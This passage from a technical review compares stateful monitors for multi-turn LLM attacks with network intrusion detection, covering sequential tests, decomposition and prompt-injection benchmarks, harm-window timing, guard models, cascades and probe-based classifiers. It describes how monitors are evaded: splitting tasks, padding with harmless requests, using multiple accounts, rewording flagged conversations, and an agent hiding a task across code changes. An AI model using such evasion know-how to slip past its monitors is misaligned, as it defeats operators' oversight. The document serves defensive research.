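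A monitor can keep a decaying sum, which adds up the scores of all turns so far but gives recent ones more weight. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to defend against people who keep rewording the same forbidden request. With each new turn, the monitor multiplies the scores of earlier turns by a factor λ, then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This works for repeated attempts because each one is suspicious in itself, but it is less suitable for slow escalation, where each turn may be only weakly suspicious. If λ is 0.5, even an endless series of equally weak signals adds up to no more than twice one signal.

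A time-decayed score can still help. THRD, another monitor that uses one, reduced the average success rate of four multi-turn attacks on three models from 71.5% to 45.7% in tests by Lin and colleagues.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more principled method in the 1940s. His *sequential test* compares two explanations of the evidence after each observation and stops as soon as one is sufficiently better supported. For a conversation monitor, the explanations are that the conversation is harmful or that it is harmless. If xᵢ records whether a warning signal fired on turn i, the *likelihood ratio* after n turns is

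Λₙ = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ P(xᵢ | harmful) / P(xᵢ | harmless).

Λ starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a new factor after each turn. The operator chooses a target detection rate d and a target false-alarm rate a, which determine two thresholds:

- Raise an alarm when Λ reaches d / a.
- Accept the conversation as harmless when Λ falls to (1 − d) / (1 − a).

Between the thresholds, the monitor waits for another turn.

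Jung, Paxson, Berger and Balakrishnan applied this test to networks in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004). An intruder who scans a network for vulnerable machines must guess which addresses are in use, so many connection attempts fail. Ordinary users mostly contact machines that exist. Each time an outside address contacts a machine it hasn't contacted before, the detector records whether the connection succeeds. A failure raises the ratio and a success lowers it. In practice, the detector identified a scanner after only four or five connection attempts. Unlike Bro's simple count, the ratio doesn't rise when a user successfully visits many websites.

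Suppose a conversation monitor has a weak signal that fires on 5% of harmless turns and 40% of harmful ones. Each turn where the signal fires multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. Each turn where it doesn't fire multiplies the ratio by 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. For 95% detection and 0.1% false alarms, the alarm threshold is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 and the lower threshold is 0.05 / 0.999, or about 0.05.

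Three firings in a row bring the ratio to 512, which is too low for an alarm, and a fourth brings it to 4,096. The firings don't have to be consecutive.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Fires | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Ratio after the turn | 8 | 5.1 | 40 | 323 | 204 | 1,634 |

The alarm comes on turn 6. On average it takes longer, because the signal is silent on most turns even in harmful conversations. Wald's approximation divides the expected final value of the logarithm of Λ by its average change per turn:

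(0.95 ln 950 + 0.05 ln 0.05) / (0.40 ln 8 + 0.60 ln 0.63) ≈ 11 turns.

The true average is slightly higher, since the formula ignores how far the last firing carries the ratio past the threshold.

A short attack can therefore finish before the monitor has enough evidence. The signal fires at least four times in only about 18% of harmful six-turn conversations. If the operator accepts 1% false alarms instead of 0.1%, the threshold falls to 95, three firings are enough, and the monitor catches about 46% of six-turn attacks.

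The lower threshold creates a different problem, because seven silent turns at the start bring the ratio below 0.05 and the test would classify the conversation as harmless. That is reasonable if a conversation is harmful or harmless throughout, but one that escalates gradually begins with harmless turns. A monitor would have to start a new test instead of stopping, and each new test is another chance for a false alarm.

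### Why turns are not independent

Multiplying the factors is valid only if, once we know whether the conversation is harmful, a firing on one turn doesn't make a firing on the next more or less likely. Conversations break this assumption because people stay on a subject. If the signal fires when a nursing student asks about overdoses, it will probably fire again on the follow-up question, and the monitor will count the same innocent fact several times as new evidence.

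Dependence between turns can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the signal fires on 5% of harmless turns overall. If turns are independent, the chance that it fires on all of the first four turns of a harmless conversation is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If it instead fires 60% of the time after a turn on which it fired, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.6³, or about 1.1%. That is already more than ten times the operator's target for false alarms.

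Harmful conversations also don't fit the model. The chance of a firing is unlikely to stay at 40% throughout a gradual escalation, since the early turns may be no more suspicious than ordinary ones. Users react to the assistant's replies, so a refusal can change what they ask next.

A monitor can account for dependence between turns by estimating how likely each new signal is given all the previous turns, first assuming the conversation is harmful and then assuming it is harmless. It divides the first estimate by the second and multiplies these ratios across turns. The product is valid even if the signals are not independent. But the monitor then needs a good model of how both kinds of conversation develop, and it has to store much more than one number.

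## What conversation monitors catch, and how early

*Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen and colleagues, June 2025) reports an early test of conversation monitors against decomposition attacks. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,641 tasks from three older collections, according to *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). Pramod and colleagues later reused the part written for AI agents, which they describe as having 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues split each harmful task into three to thirteen requests, usually about seven, and people checked the results. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of the 582 tasks.

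Chen and colleagues' monitor gives a language model the user's requests so far and has it estimate the probability that they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked only for the probability. In others, they added a list of harm categories or eight worked examples, or told the model to write down up to five guesses about the user's goal and rate each one. They ran the monitor on ten models. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary, a small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning did better than large reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into the sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

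Chen and colleagues counted an alarm as a success if it came at or before the labelled request, so an alarm on the first request always counted as a success. Their data contain no assistant replies, so the test measures whether a monitor can infer a goal from a list of requests and can't show whether the assistant did anything harmful. Sun and colleagues add that the monitor needs a stable user identity, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts.

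### The October 2026 benchmark

Pramod and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model, to write all the missing assistant replies and invent the result of every tool the assistant used. They then added three other kinds of conversation, for a total of 6,219 conversations.

| Part of the benchmark | Conversations | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 1,165 | 582 harmful, 583 harmless |
| Split tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | All harmful |
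| Copies that end in a refusal | 1,644 | Three for each of 548 harmful split tasks |
| Instructions injected through tools | 2,828 | The assistant obeys in 1,881 and refuses in 947 |

Gemma wrote all of these conversations, so a monitor might detect its writing habits instead of the harm. Gemma was also given the harmful goal, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked. To test whether this affected detection, the researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful conversations without giving it the goal. One monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewritten versions, so knowledge of the goal made little difference. The conversations may still contain other quirks of Gemma's writing.

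The benchmark compares 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are prompts for a general-purpose model, including nine from Chen and colleagues, and three use guard models. Each prompted monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10, and the score is normally the average of five answers. The researchers allowed a monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, which would interrupt many conversations in a busy service. A stricter limit would have ruled out most of the designs. When the researchers tested three core monitors on two kinds of attack, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at a 2% limit.

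### What the history adds

Gemma had a recall of 78% on split tasks when used as a message filter that read only the assistant's current message, and 96% when used as a conversation monitor that read the full history.

Those two monitors also rate different things. The filter rates how harmful the assistant's action is, while the conversation monitor rates the overall aim of all the tasks. It is fairer to compare the filter with the full-history monitor that rates only the assistant's current action. That monitor's recall was 94%, so most of the improvement seems to come from including the history.

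A recall of 78% is surprisingly high for a filter with no memory, given that the guards in DecompBench passed about 97% of the pieces. But Kothamasu and colleagues required every piece to be harmless, whereas Pramod and colleagues calculated recall only on conversations in which a labelling model had found at least one assistant action that was harmful in itself. These made up 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful conversations about split tasks in the October benchmark. The gap between the filter and the conversation monitor would probably be much wider for a case like the food shop, where no single answer breaks a rule.

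Mixing in harmless requests lowered the recall of the prompted monitors by at most 5 percentage points, less than Chen and colleagues' result might suggest. The extra requests lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 to about 42 messages, which is still short enough for a current model to read in full.

The benchmark partly supports the claim that small models are good enough. A two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a recall of 88% when it read the full history. Chen and colleagues' worked examples were less effective on the benchmark. With those prompts, Gemma gave its highest score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the limit. Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output dozens of times longer. It slightly improved Gemma's ability to separate harmful from harmless conversations and slightly reduced Qwen3.6's.

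The form of the score also affects the choice of alarm threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message one whole-number score instead of an average of five, so an operator could not set a useful threshold between 9 and 10. A threshold of 9 flagged too many harmless conversations, and a threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones.

### The harm window

Recall counts an alarm wherever it comes, even after the harm is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measure whether the first alarm falls inside the *harm window*, the stretch from the assistant's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. They define it with three points in the conversation:

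- E is the first message in which the assistant commits to something harmful.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the user's harmful goal.
- X is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out the goal. If there is no such call, X is the same as O.

An alarm counts if it falls within the window W, which runs from E to X. In the researchers' example of the password-stealing e-mail, the assistant writes the draft at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25, which is E. It commits to passing on the stolen data at message 67 and does so at message 68, which is X. An alarm at message 14 is too early, because a draft harms nobody, and an alarm at message 71 is too late.

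If t* is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, the aim is to

maximise P(t* ∈ W | harmful), subject to P(any alarm | harmless) ≤ 0.1.

The table gives the results for split tasks with Gemma as the monitor. The second and third columns use whichever permitted threshold gave the best result on the test conversations. An operator can't choose a threshold that way, so the last four columns use a threshold the researchers set beforehand using separate harmless conversations. The monitor in the last row first picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation history, then scores only those quotations and the user's opening message.

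| Monitor | Recall | First alarm in window, best threshold | In window, fixed threshold | Too early | Too late | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, rates the action | 78% | 33% | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Full history, rates the overall aim | 96% | 17% | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |
| Full history, rates the action | 94% | 43% | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Quotations from the history | 93% | 50% | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |

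The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing. Even the best design raised its first alarm within the window in only half of the harmful conversations, and nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early.

Reading the history also helps less with timing than with recall. The researchers repeated the fixed-threshold test with 500 random selections of harmless conversations. On average, the message filter's first alarm was in the window 33% of the time, compared with 26% for the full-history monitor that rated the same kind of action. A full-history monitor can raise an alarm sooner, but alarms before the window don't count.

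### Are early alarms mistakes?

Some of the early alarms come just one message too soon. The monitor that rates the overall aim also runs on user messages, and it often raises its alarm on the request just before the assistant's first harmful act. The window always opens on an assistant message, so that alarm comes too early to count. When Pramod and colleagues used only the monitor's scores on assistant messages, the share of first alarms that fell in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

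For a monitor that can block a reply, the user's request is a very good place to raise the alarm. In the food shop, the first four answers are permitted, so the window would contain only the assistant's answer about anchovy. An alarm on the customer's question would count as too early, even though it is the last chance to stop the assistant from writing the answer.

Other alarms come while the assistant is still preparing. The researchers examined 21 that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen flagged steps such as drafting a forged document or looking up a target, which the labelling rules deliberately exclude. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one had no harmful content behind it. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

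The labels are uncertain by a few messages. Claude Opus 5 marked the start of each window without knowing where DecomposedHarm had placed the harm, and no person labelled the windows. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same conversations under the same rules, it chose the same message in 27. The disagreements were mostly about whether an action was harmful at all.

Whether an early alarm is a mistake depends on what the operator does with it. An alarm during preparation is useful if it leads to closer monitoring. If it ends the conversation, the operator is acting on a guess about the user's next request, and some people who draft a suspicious document never send it. An alarm on the first request gets full credit under Chen and colleagues' scoring, while an alarm even one message before the harm gets none under the harm window, so the same monitor can score very well under one rule and poorly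 under the other. Late alarms, which let harm through, made up no more than 3% of cases for any monitor whose timing the researchers broke down.

The opening turns of a conversation also give some evidence of whether an attack will succeed, but it is too weak to justify blocking anyone. *PsychoPass* (2026) tries to predict which multi-turn attacks will succeed from how the exchange between user and assistant develops. Using the first four turns of six-turn conversations, it reached an AUC of about 0.65. The AUC here is the probability that a random successful attack scores higher than a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard 4, which judged messages without regard to how the conversation was developing, did no better than chance on the same turns.

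### Conversations that end in a refusal

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors respond to what the assistant does or to how dangerous the conversation sounds. They copied 548 harmful conversations up to a chosen point and replaced the assistant's next step with a refusal. In one copy the assistant refused at the first harmful step, in another at the final goal, and in a third somewhere in between. In the first copy the assistant never does anything harmful, so the researchers count any alarm as false.

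| Monitor (Gemma) | Flagged, refusal at first harmful step | Flagged, refusal at final goal | Average score of the refusal itself (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, rates the action | 28% | 65% | 1.0 |
| Full history, rates the action | 47% | 83% | 1.0 |
| Full history, rates the overall aim | 95% | 97% | 9.3 |

The monitor that rates the overall aim treated the refusal as one of the most suspicious messages in the conversation. When an assistant declines because the tasks look like fraud, its refusal describes them as fraud, and the monitor counts that description as evidence of bad intentions.

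The other two monitors rated the refusals as safe, and their false alarms came from earlier messages. They still flagged far more than 10% of the conversations, the rate their thresholds allowed for ordinary harmless ones. The full-history monitor could tell a harmful reply from a refusal, but it had usually raised an alarm before either occurred. In an earlier set of 582 pairs, where the refusal came at the final goal, it scored the harmful reply higher in 561 pairs and the two equally in the other 21.

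In the middle column, many of the alarms are legitimate, because the assistant had already taken harmful steps before it refused. Even in the first column, the term "false alarm" is debatable, because the user did ask for help with something harmful. A company that wants to find such users would want the alarm, but one with a small review team might prefer to focus on conversations in which the assistant complied, so the two would need different labels for the same data.

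### Instructions injected through tools

In a *prompt injection* attack, the harmful instruction comes from material the assistant reads with a tool, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the user may know nothing about it. Pramod and colleagues took recorded conversations from AgentDojo, an existing test of such attacks, and cut them off around the point where the injected instruction reached the assistant. Gemma then wrote harmful continuations, in which the assistant obeys the instruction, and harmless ones, in which it refuses and finishes the user's task.

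The monitor that rates the overall aim could barely separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.52. Because both groups contain the malicious instruction, the monitor gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless conversations, so its false-positive rate was at least 63% at any threshold. The full-history monitor that rates the assistant's action had a recall of 99.7%. Its first alarm fell inside the harm window 95% of the time, even though the typical window was two messages long.

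Chen and colleagues' prompts failed in this test because they included the user's messages and the tool results but not the assistant's replies, which left no way to tell whether the assistant had obeyed. When the researchers added the replies and asked instead about the assistant's latest action, the basic prompt's AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

This resembles Ptacek and Newsham's insertion attack, in which the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects. When the assistant ignores an injected instruction, the instruction is still in the monitor's copy of the conversation. A passive network monitor often can't determine what the receiver did with a packet, but a conversation monitor usually can determine how the assistant handled an instruction, because the record includes the assistant's reply and tool calls.

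The 63% figure would not apply to ordinary traffic, because every harmless conversation in this part of the benchmark contains an attack. The poor result shows that a monitor that checks for bad intentions can't distinguish injections that worked from those that failed. It may still be good at detecting attempts, and a security team might want to hear about the failed ones too.

### Guard models and "session-level" checks

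The guard models in the benchmark read the conversation so far each time the assistant wrote something. On split tasks without extra requests, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 83% with its own list of harm categories and 90% with a list written for the benchmark, while Qwen3Guard reached 69%. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, missed almost everything in Shen and colleagues' technical dialogues. The material probably explains much of the difference, since an agent logging in to someone else's account is easier to recognise as harmful than a chemistry answer that completes a dangerous set.

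Recall on injected instructions fell to 49% and 52% for the two versions of Llama Guard 4 and to 24% for Qwen3Guard. The models' category lists don't cover an assistant that follows an instruction its user never gave, and the benchmark's own list didn't help much.

A 2025 survey, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, found that guards called "session-level" did badly against multi-turn attacks. In its tests, the label covers three guards that read the assistant's reply as well as the user's prompt. The survey compares them with versions that read only the prompt, using each guard to protect Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Without a guard, the multi-turn attack ActorAttack, which uses 600 attacks written in advance, succeeded 23% of the time. X-Teaming, which adapts its messages to the target's replies, succeeded 91% of the time.

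| Guard | ActorAttack success, prompt only | ActorAttack success, with reply | X-Teaming success, prompt only | X-Teaming success, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22% | 22% | 91% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 15% | 15% | 96% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | 14% | 11% | 92% | 95% |

Reading the reply helped slightly in one case against the fixed attacks, but it didn't help in any case that matters against the adaptive ones. The X-Teaming test had only 100 harmful goals, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The guards and the model they protected are older, and none of the guards was designed like TurnGate, which looks for the reply that completes a harmful capability.

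The guardrail survey also reports that the same three guards raised fewer false alarms when they read the reply. WildGuard's false-positive rate fell from more than 10% to less than 5% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The improvement must have come from the reply, not the fuller interaction history that the survey credits, because these test cases were single prompts with no earlier turns. A harmless reply is good evidence that the prompt was harmless too, and a guard can use that evidence without remembering earlier turns.

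### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Similar monitoring rules can perform very differently depending on which attacks they are tested on. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores conversations with a rule that combines the worst turn with the build-up over time, and reports 90.8% recall at a 1.2% false-positive rate on 10,654 conversations. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested CUSUM, an established statistical rule that keeps a running total of the evidence from each turn, with a floor of zero. It flagged only 12% of the jailbreaks that had succeeded against a model, whereas the 90.8% figure covers all the attacks in a collection, whether or not they worked. Successful attacks probably have fewer obvious warning signs, and they are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

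The October benchmark is also fixed, since its simulated users follow a script and don't react to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues tried to make up for this with a small experiment. For each kind of attack, they took 40 conversations that a monitor had flagged and had Gemma reword them up to five times, using information about what had triggered the flag. For any kind of attack, at most 5 of the 40 escaped detection and were still harmful. When the full-history monitor that rates actions was set to its 10% threshold, one split task and no injection attacks escaped it.

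That is encouraging, but the rewriting model could change only the words around the assistant's actions, and a monitor that rates actions should be hard to fool by rewording. A real attacker could reach the same goal through different actions.

Attackers with that freedom have done much better in tests where the AI agent is the adversary. In SLEIGHT-Bench, which Pramod and colleagues cite for comparison, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials of each, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also cite work by Hills and colleagues, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several separate changes to a program. Giving the monitors more of the history did not stop the attack. The only monitor that caught the agent kept a record of how suspicious signs built up from one change to the next.

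## The computing, delay and memory that state requires

A monitor that keeps state needs memory to store its records and computing time to consult them, which may make users wait. Network engineers faced these problems first and measured them on real traffic.

### Memory for ordinary and hostile traffic

In *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries*, Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005) designed hardware that rebuilds TCP streams at high speed for a program that searches them for attacks. To find out how much memory the hardware would need, they studied packet headers from two universities, a research laboratory, a supercomputer center and a company. Each site had between 3,000 and 50,000 machines.

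The hardware can pass on data immediately if it arrives in order, and has to store only data that arrives ahead of a missing piece. Between 2% and 19% of connections had such a gap, but most gaps closed within a hundredth of a second, so little data was waiting at any moment. The most data waiting at once at any site was 560 KB, at a university with 50,000 machines. Dharmapurikar and Paxson concluded that less than a megabyte is enough for a site with several thousand machines.

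An attacker can fill that memory by opening gaps and never closing them. The design therefore allows each connection only one gap and a limited amount of stored data, and allows each outside machine only one connection with a gap. To use more memory, an attacker has to control more machines. If the memory still fills up, the hardware discards a random block, which most likely belongs to the attacker because the attacker's data take up most of the space.

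Dharmapurikar and Paxson calculated that, with 512 MB of memory and a limit of 25 KB per connection, fewer than 20,000 attacking machines would do no damage. An attacker would need over 100,000 machines, each sending 10 megabits a second, to break more than 100 legitimate connections a second. But 512 MB is about 900 times what the busiest site used in normal operation, so almost all of this memory is there to withstand attacks.

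### Reassembling only odd-looking traffic

Memory is a bigger problem when a device must follow many connections at high speed. *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi, 2006) reports that the industry expected intrusion prevention products to track a million connections at once. The number is high because a device that quickly discarded its records of idle connections would be open to the "Sneakers" attack. Each record takes at least 128 bits, and probably ten times as much if the device also normalises the traffic.

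An alternative, Split-Detect, fully reassembles only the connections that look odd. It cuts each attack signature into pieces of at least four bytes and checks every packet for a complete piece. To avoid a match, an attacker has to split every piece across packets, which forces most of the signature into very small packets. If "ATTACK SIGNATURE" is cut into four pieces of four characters, a packet from the middle can carry at most six characters of it without containing a whole piece.

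A fast chip looks for complete pieces and counts small packets that arrive close together or out of order. It keeps no record of a connection until a small packet arrives on it. When a complete piece appears or the count gets too high, the chip hands the connection to a slower processor that does full reassembly. The chip has already sent that processor copies of the earlier small packets, so the processor also has the start of the attack.

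Varghese and colleagues simulated the design on recorded traffic from four networks. The slow processor handled 3% to 12% of the bytes. The fast chip kept records for 5% to 8% of connections on three networks and 21% on the fourth, which had by far the fewest connections. They summarise the result as about 10% of the usual processing and storage. The simulation had no signatures loaded, so it leaves out innocent traffic that would match a piece of a signature by accident.

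They also prove that the design catches every way of splitting a signature, but the proof needs three assumptions:

- The receiver resets a connection if it gets two conflicting versions of the same data. Without this check, an attacker could use overlaps to hide one useful byte in each large packet.
- The operator accepts a match that lacks the first and last pieces of the signature, because an attacker can hide those in large packets.
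- The signature is an exact string or a pattern of fixed length.

The first assumption requires a change to operating systems, and it still doesn't hold in general. In Aubard and colleagues' tests 19 years later, Windows kept the oldest version of conflicting TCP data.

A conversation monitor can also use a check that needs little computing to decide which cases get one that needs much more. It is hard to find a signal for the first check to detect, since the questions in the food shop's chat are neither unusually short nor out of order.

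### Rereading a conversation

A conversation takes up little space as text, since ten thousand tokens of English come to roughly 50 KB. Processing those tokens takes much more computing than storing them, because a guard model has to do a large calculation for each one.

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each. A filter that judges each turn once reads 20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole history after every turn reads 500 tokens after the first, 1,000 after the second and 10,000 after the last, which adds up to

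500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens.

Over n turns of m tokens each, the monitor reads m × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples that number. At 100 turns of 500 tokens, the monitor reads about 2.5 million tokens and the filter reads 50,000.

### Caches and summaries

Much of this rereading repeats earlier work. A language model computes numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. *SwiftCache* (2026) explains that a server can keep these numbers in a *cache* between turns, so it has to compute only those for the new tokens. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) points out that without a cache, the server must process the whole history again on every turn.

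*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) cites prices for Claude Sonnet under which cached input costs a tenth of the standard rate. In the example, 95,000 of the 105,000 tokens are repeats, which cost as much as 9,500 new tokens when cached. The whole conversation then costs as much as 19,500 new tokens, not counting any charge for storing the cache. That is about twice the cost of the message filter, compared with more than ten times without caching.

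Even with caching, the computing required grows faster than the conversation, because the model has to process each new token against everything before it. *Omni-Flow* (2026) timed three serving systems over 50 turns that included images and speech. All three reused cached history and still slowed down as the conversation went on, partly for this reason.

A cache also needs far more memory than the text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 KB per token, or 1.3 GB for the 10,000-token conversation. A server can move the cache to slower memory, but *SwiftCache* notes that loading it back adds to the delay. When memory runs short, the system in *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* discards the stalest parts of conversations first. Discarding parts of the cache is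 less dangerous than discarding packets, because an operator who keeps the transcript can recompute the cache.

The cached numbers are specific to one model, so a separate guard model can't use the main model's cache and needs its own.

A running summary keeps the amount the monitor reads each turn from growing with the conversation. If the monitor reads the latest turn and a 300-token summary of the rest, it reads 15,700 tokens over 20 turns and 79,700 over 100. It also has to write a new summary each time, which adds up to 6,000 tokens over 20 turns. However, summaries barely improved Shen and colleagues' guard models, which still missed most harmful dialogues.

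### Cascades and probes

A *cascade* runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate its cost as

C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the first check, C₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. They leave harmful traffic out of f because they assume it is a tiny part of the total.

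A probe needs very little extra computing as a first check, because it reads activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use 0.1% of the main model's computing as an illustrative figure for a simple probe, because the true value depends on confidential details. Their dedicated classifiers use between 0.6% and 25%. If a 0.1% probe checks all traffic and passes 5% of it to a 25% classifier, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%.

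The table applies these methods to conversations with 500 tokens per turn, counting a cached token as a tenth of a token. The row for summaries leaves out the computing needed to write them. The last row leaves out the computing needed to run the probe and is based on the assumption that the probe flags turns evenly throughout the conversation.

| What the guard model reads | 20 turns | 100 turns |
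|---|---|---|
| Each turn once | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| The whole history after every turn | 105,000 | 2,525,000 |
| The whole history, with earlier turns cached | 19,500 | 297,500 |
| The latest turn and a 300-token summary | 15,700 | 79,700 |
| The whole history, but only after the 5% of turns that a probe flags | 5,250 | 126,250 |

In conversations shorter than 39 turns, the last method uses less computing than a message filter, even though the guard model reads the full history whenever it runs. Keeping state therefore doesn't have to take much computing, provided that the first check flags the right turns.

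That condition is hard to meet if the first check reads one message at a time. It would pass all five of the food shop's allergy questions, and the second check would never run. A probe has a better chance of meeting the condition because the activations it reads also depend on earlier messages, though it may not have learned to use that information.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades on prompts about biological weapons. With the best first checks, a cascade used less than a tenth of the computing needed to run the strongest classifier on every prompt, and it detected harmful prompts almost as well. But the attacks in the test did not target these classifiers. The researchers warn that if an attacker gets a prompt past the weak first check, the strong classifier never runs on it.

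### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the resources its monitors use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which is named after its *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used this list to generate training examples. One classifier judged the user's input, and another judged the model's output without receiving the input.

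The researchers tested a version that blocked information about chemical weapons. The classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They increased the computing needed to run Sonnet by an estimated 23.7%. The estimate is based on the cost per token for a sample of ordinary queries and assumes that the classifiers use caching efficiently.

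In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the protected model's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, a difference of about 19 conversations. In automated tests, the protected model blocked 95% of attacks and the unprotected one blocked 14%.

The paper's best-known result comes from a test of an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, outside testers failed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The later version, which needs less computing, did not go through the same test.

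### The January 2026 version

Attackers had exploited the separate checks, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with the exchange classifier. It was more robust but used 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers, because a larger model now processed the output.

They then reduced its computation in two steps. The first was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one processed all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The updated main classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade contributed only about a factor of two. The small classifier made up 77% of the remaining computation because it still processed all traffic.

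The second step replaced the small classifier with a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe checks each exchange as the model writes. It averages its scores over time so that one odd token doesn't cause an alarm, which requires storing only one number between tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange. The final score combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45.

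The table compares the four designs. It gives computing as a percentage of what the separate classifiers added. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Computing | Refusals in production | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
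| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic's headline figures for the final design use different baselines. The paper's "40x" reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Relative to the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an overhead of roughly 1% relative to running Claude Opus 4 with no classifiers. The 23.7% overhead for the first version was relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 costs more to run, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage to its cost.

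The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from December 2025, when the system ran on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% was an increase in the share of conversations with a refusal, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the system flagged. A conversation contains several queries, so a rate per conversation is normally higher. The researchers' rebuilt version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

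Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in the required detail. The discovery rate, 0.005 per thousand attempts, was the lowest of the four, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If the final design had the same rate as the separate classifiers, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

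The four designs also protected different models during testing, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascades. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, although participants in the program had not.

The reduction in computing is much better established than the improvement in security. Both apply only to classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A monitor for every kind of misuse would have to recognise much more, and its first check would probably escalate more traffic.

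### Probes over long contexts

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, in which probes trained on short prompts could fail badly on long ones. They often fail because they average their scores across tokens, which hides a few high scores just as averaging over turns does.

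Taking a maximum instead of an average avoids this. The researchers prefer what they call a rolling attention probe, which computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier. The harmless conversations are about computer security and resemble the attacks.

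| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
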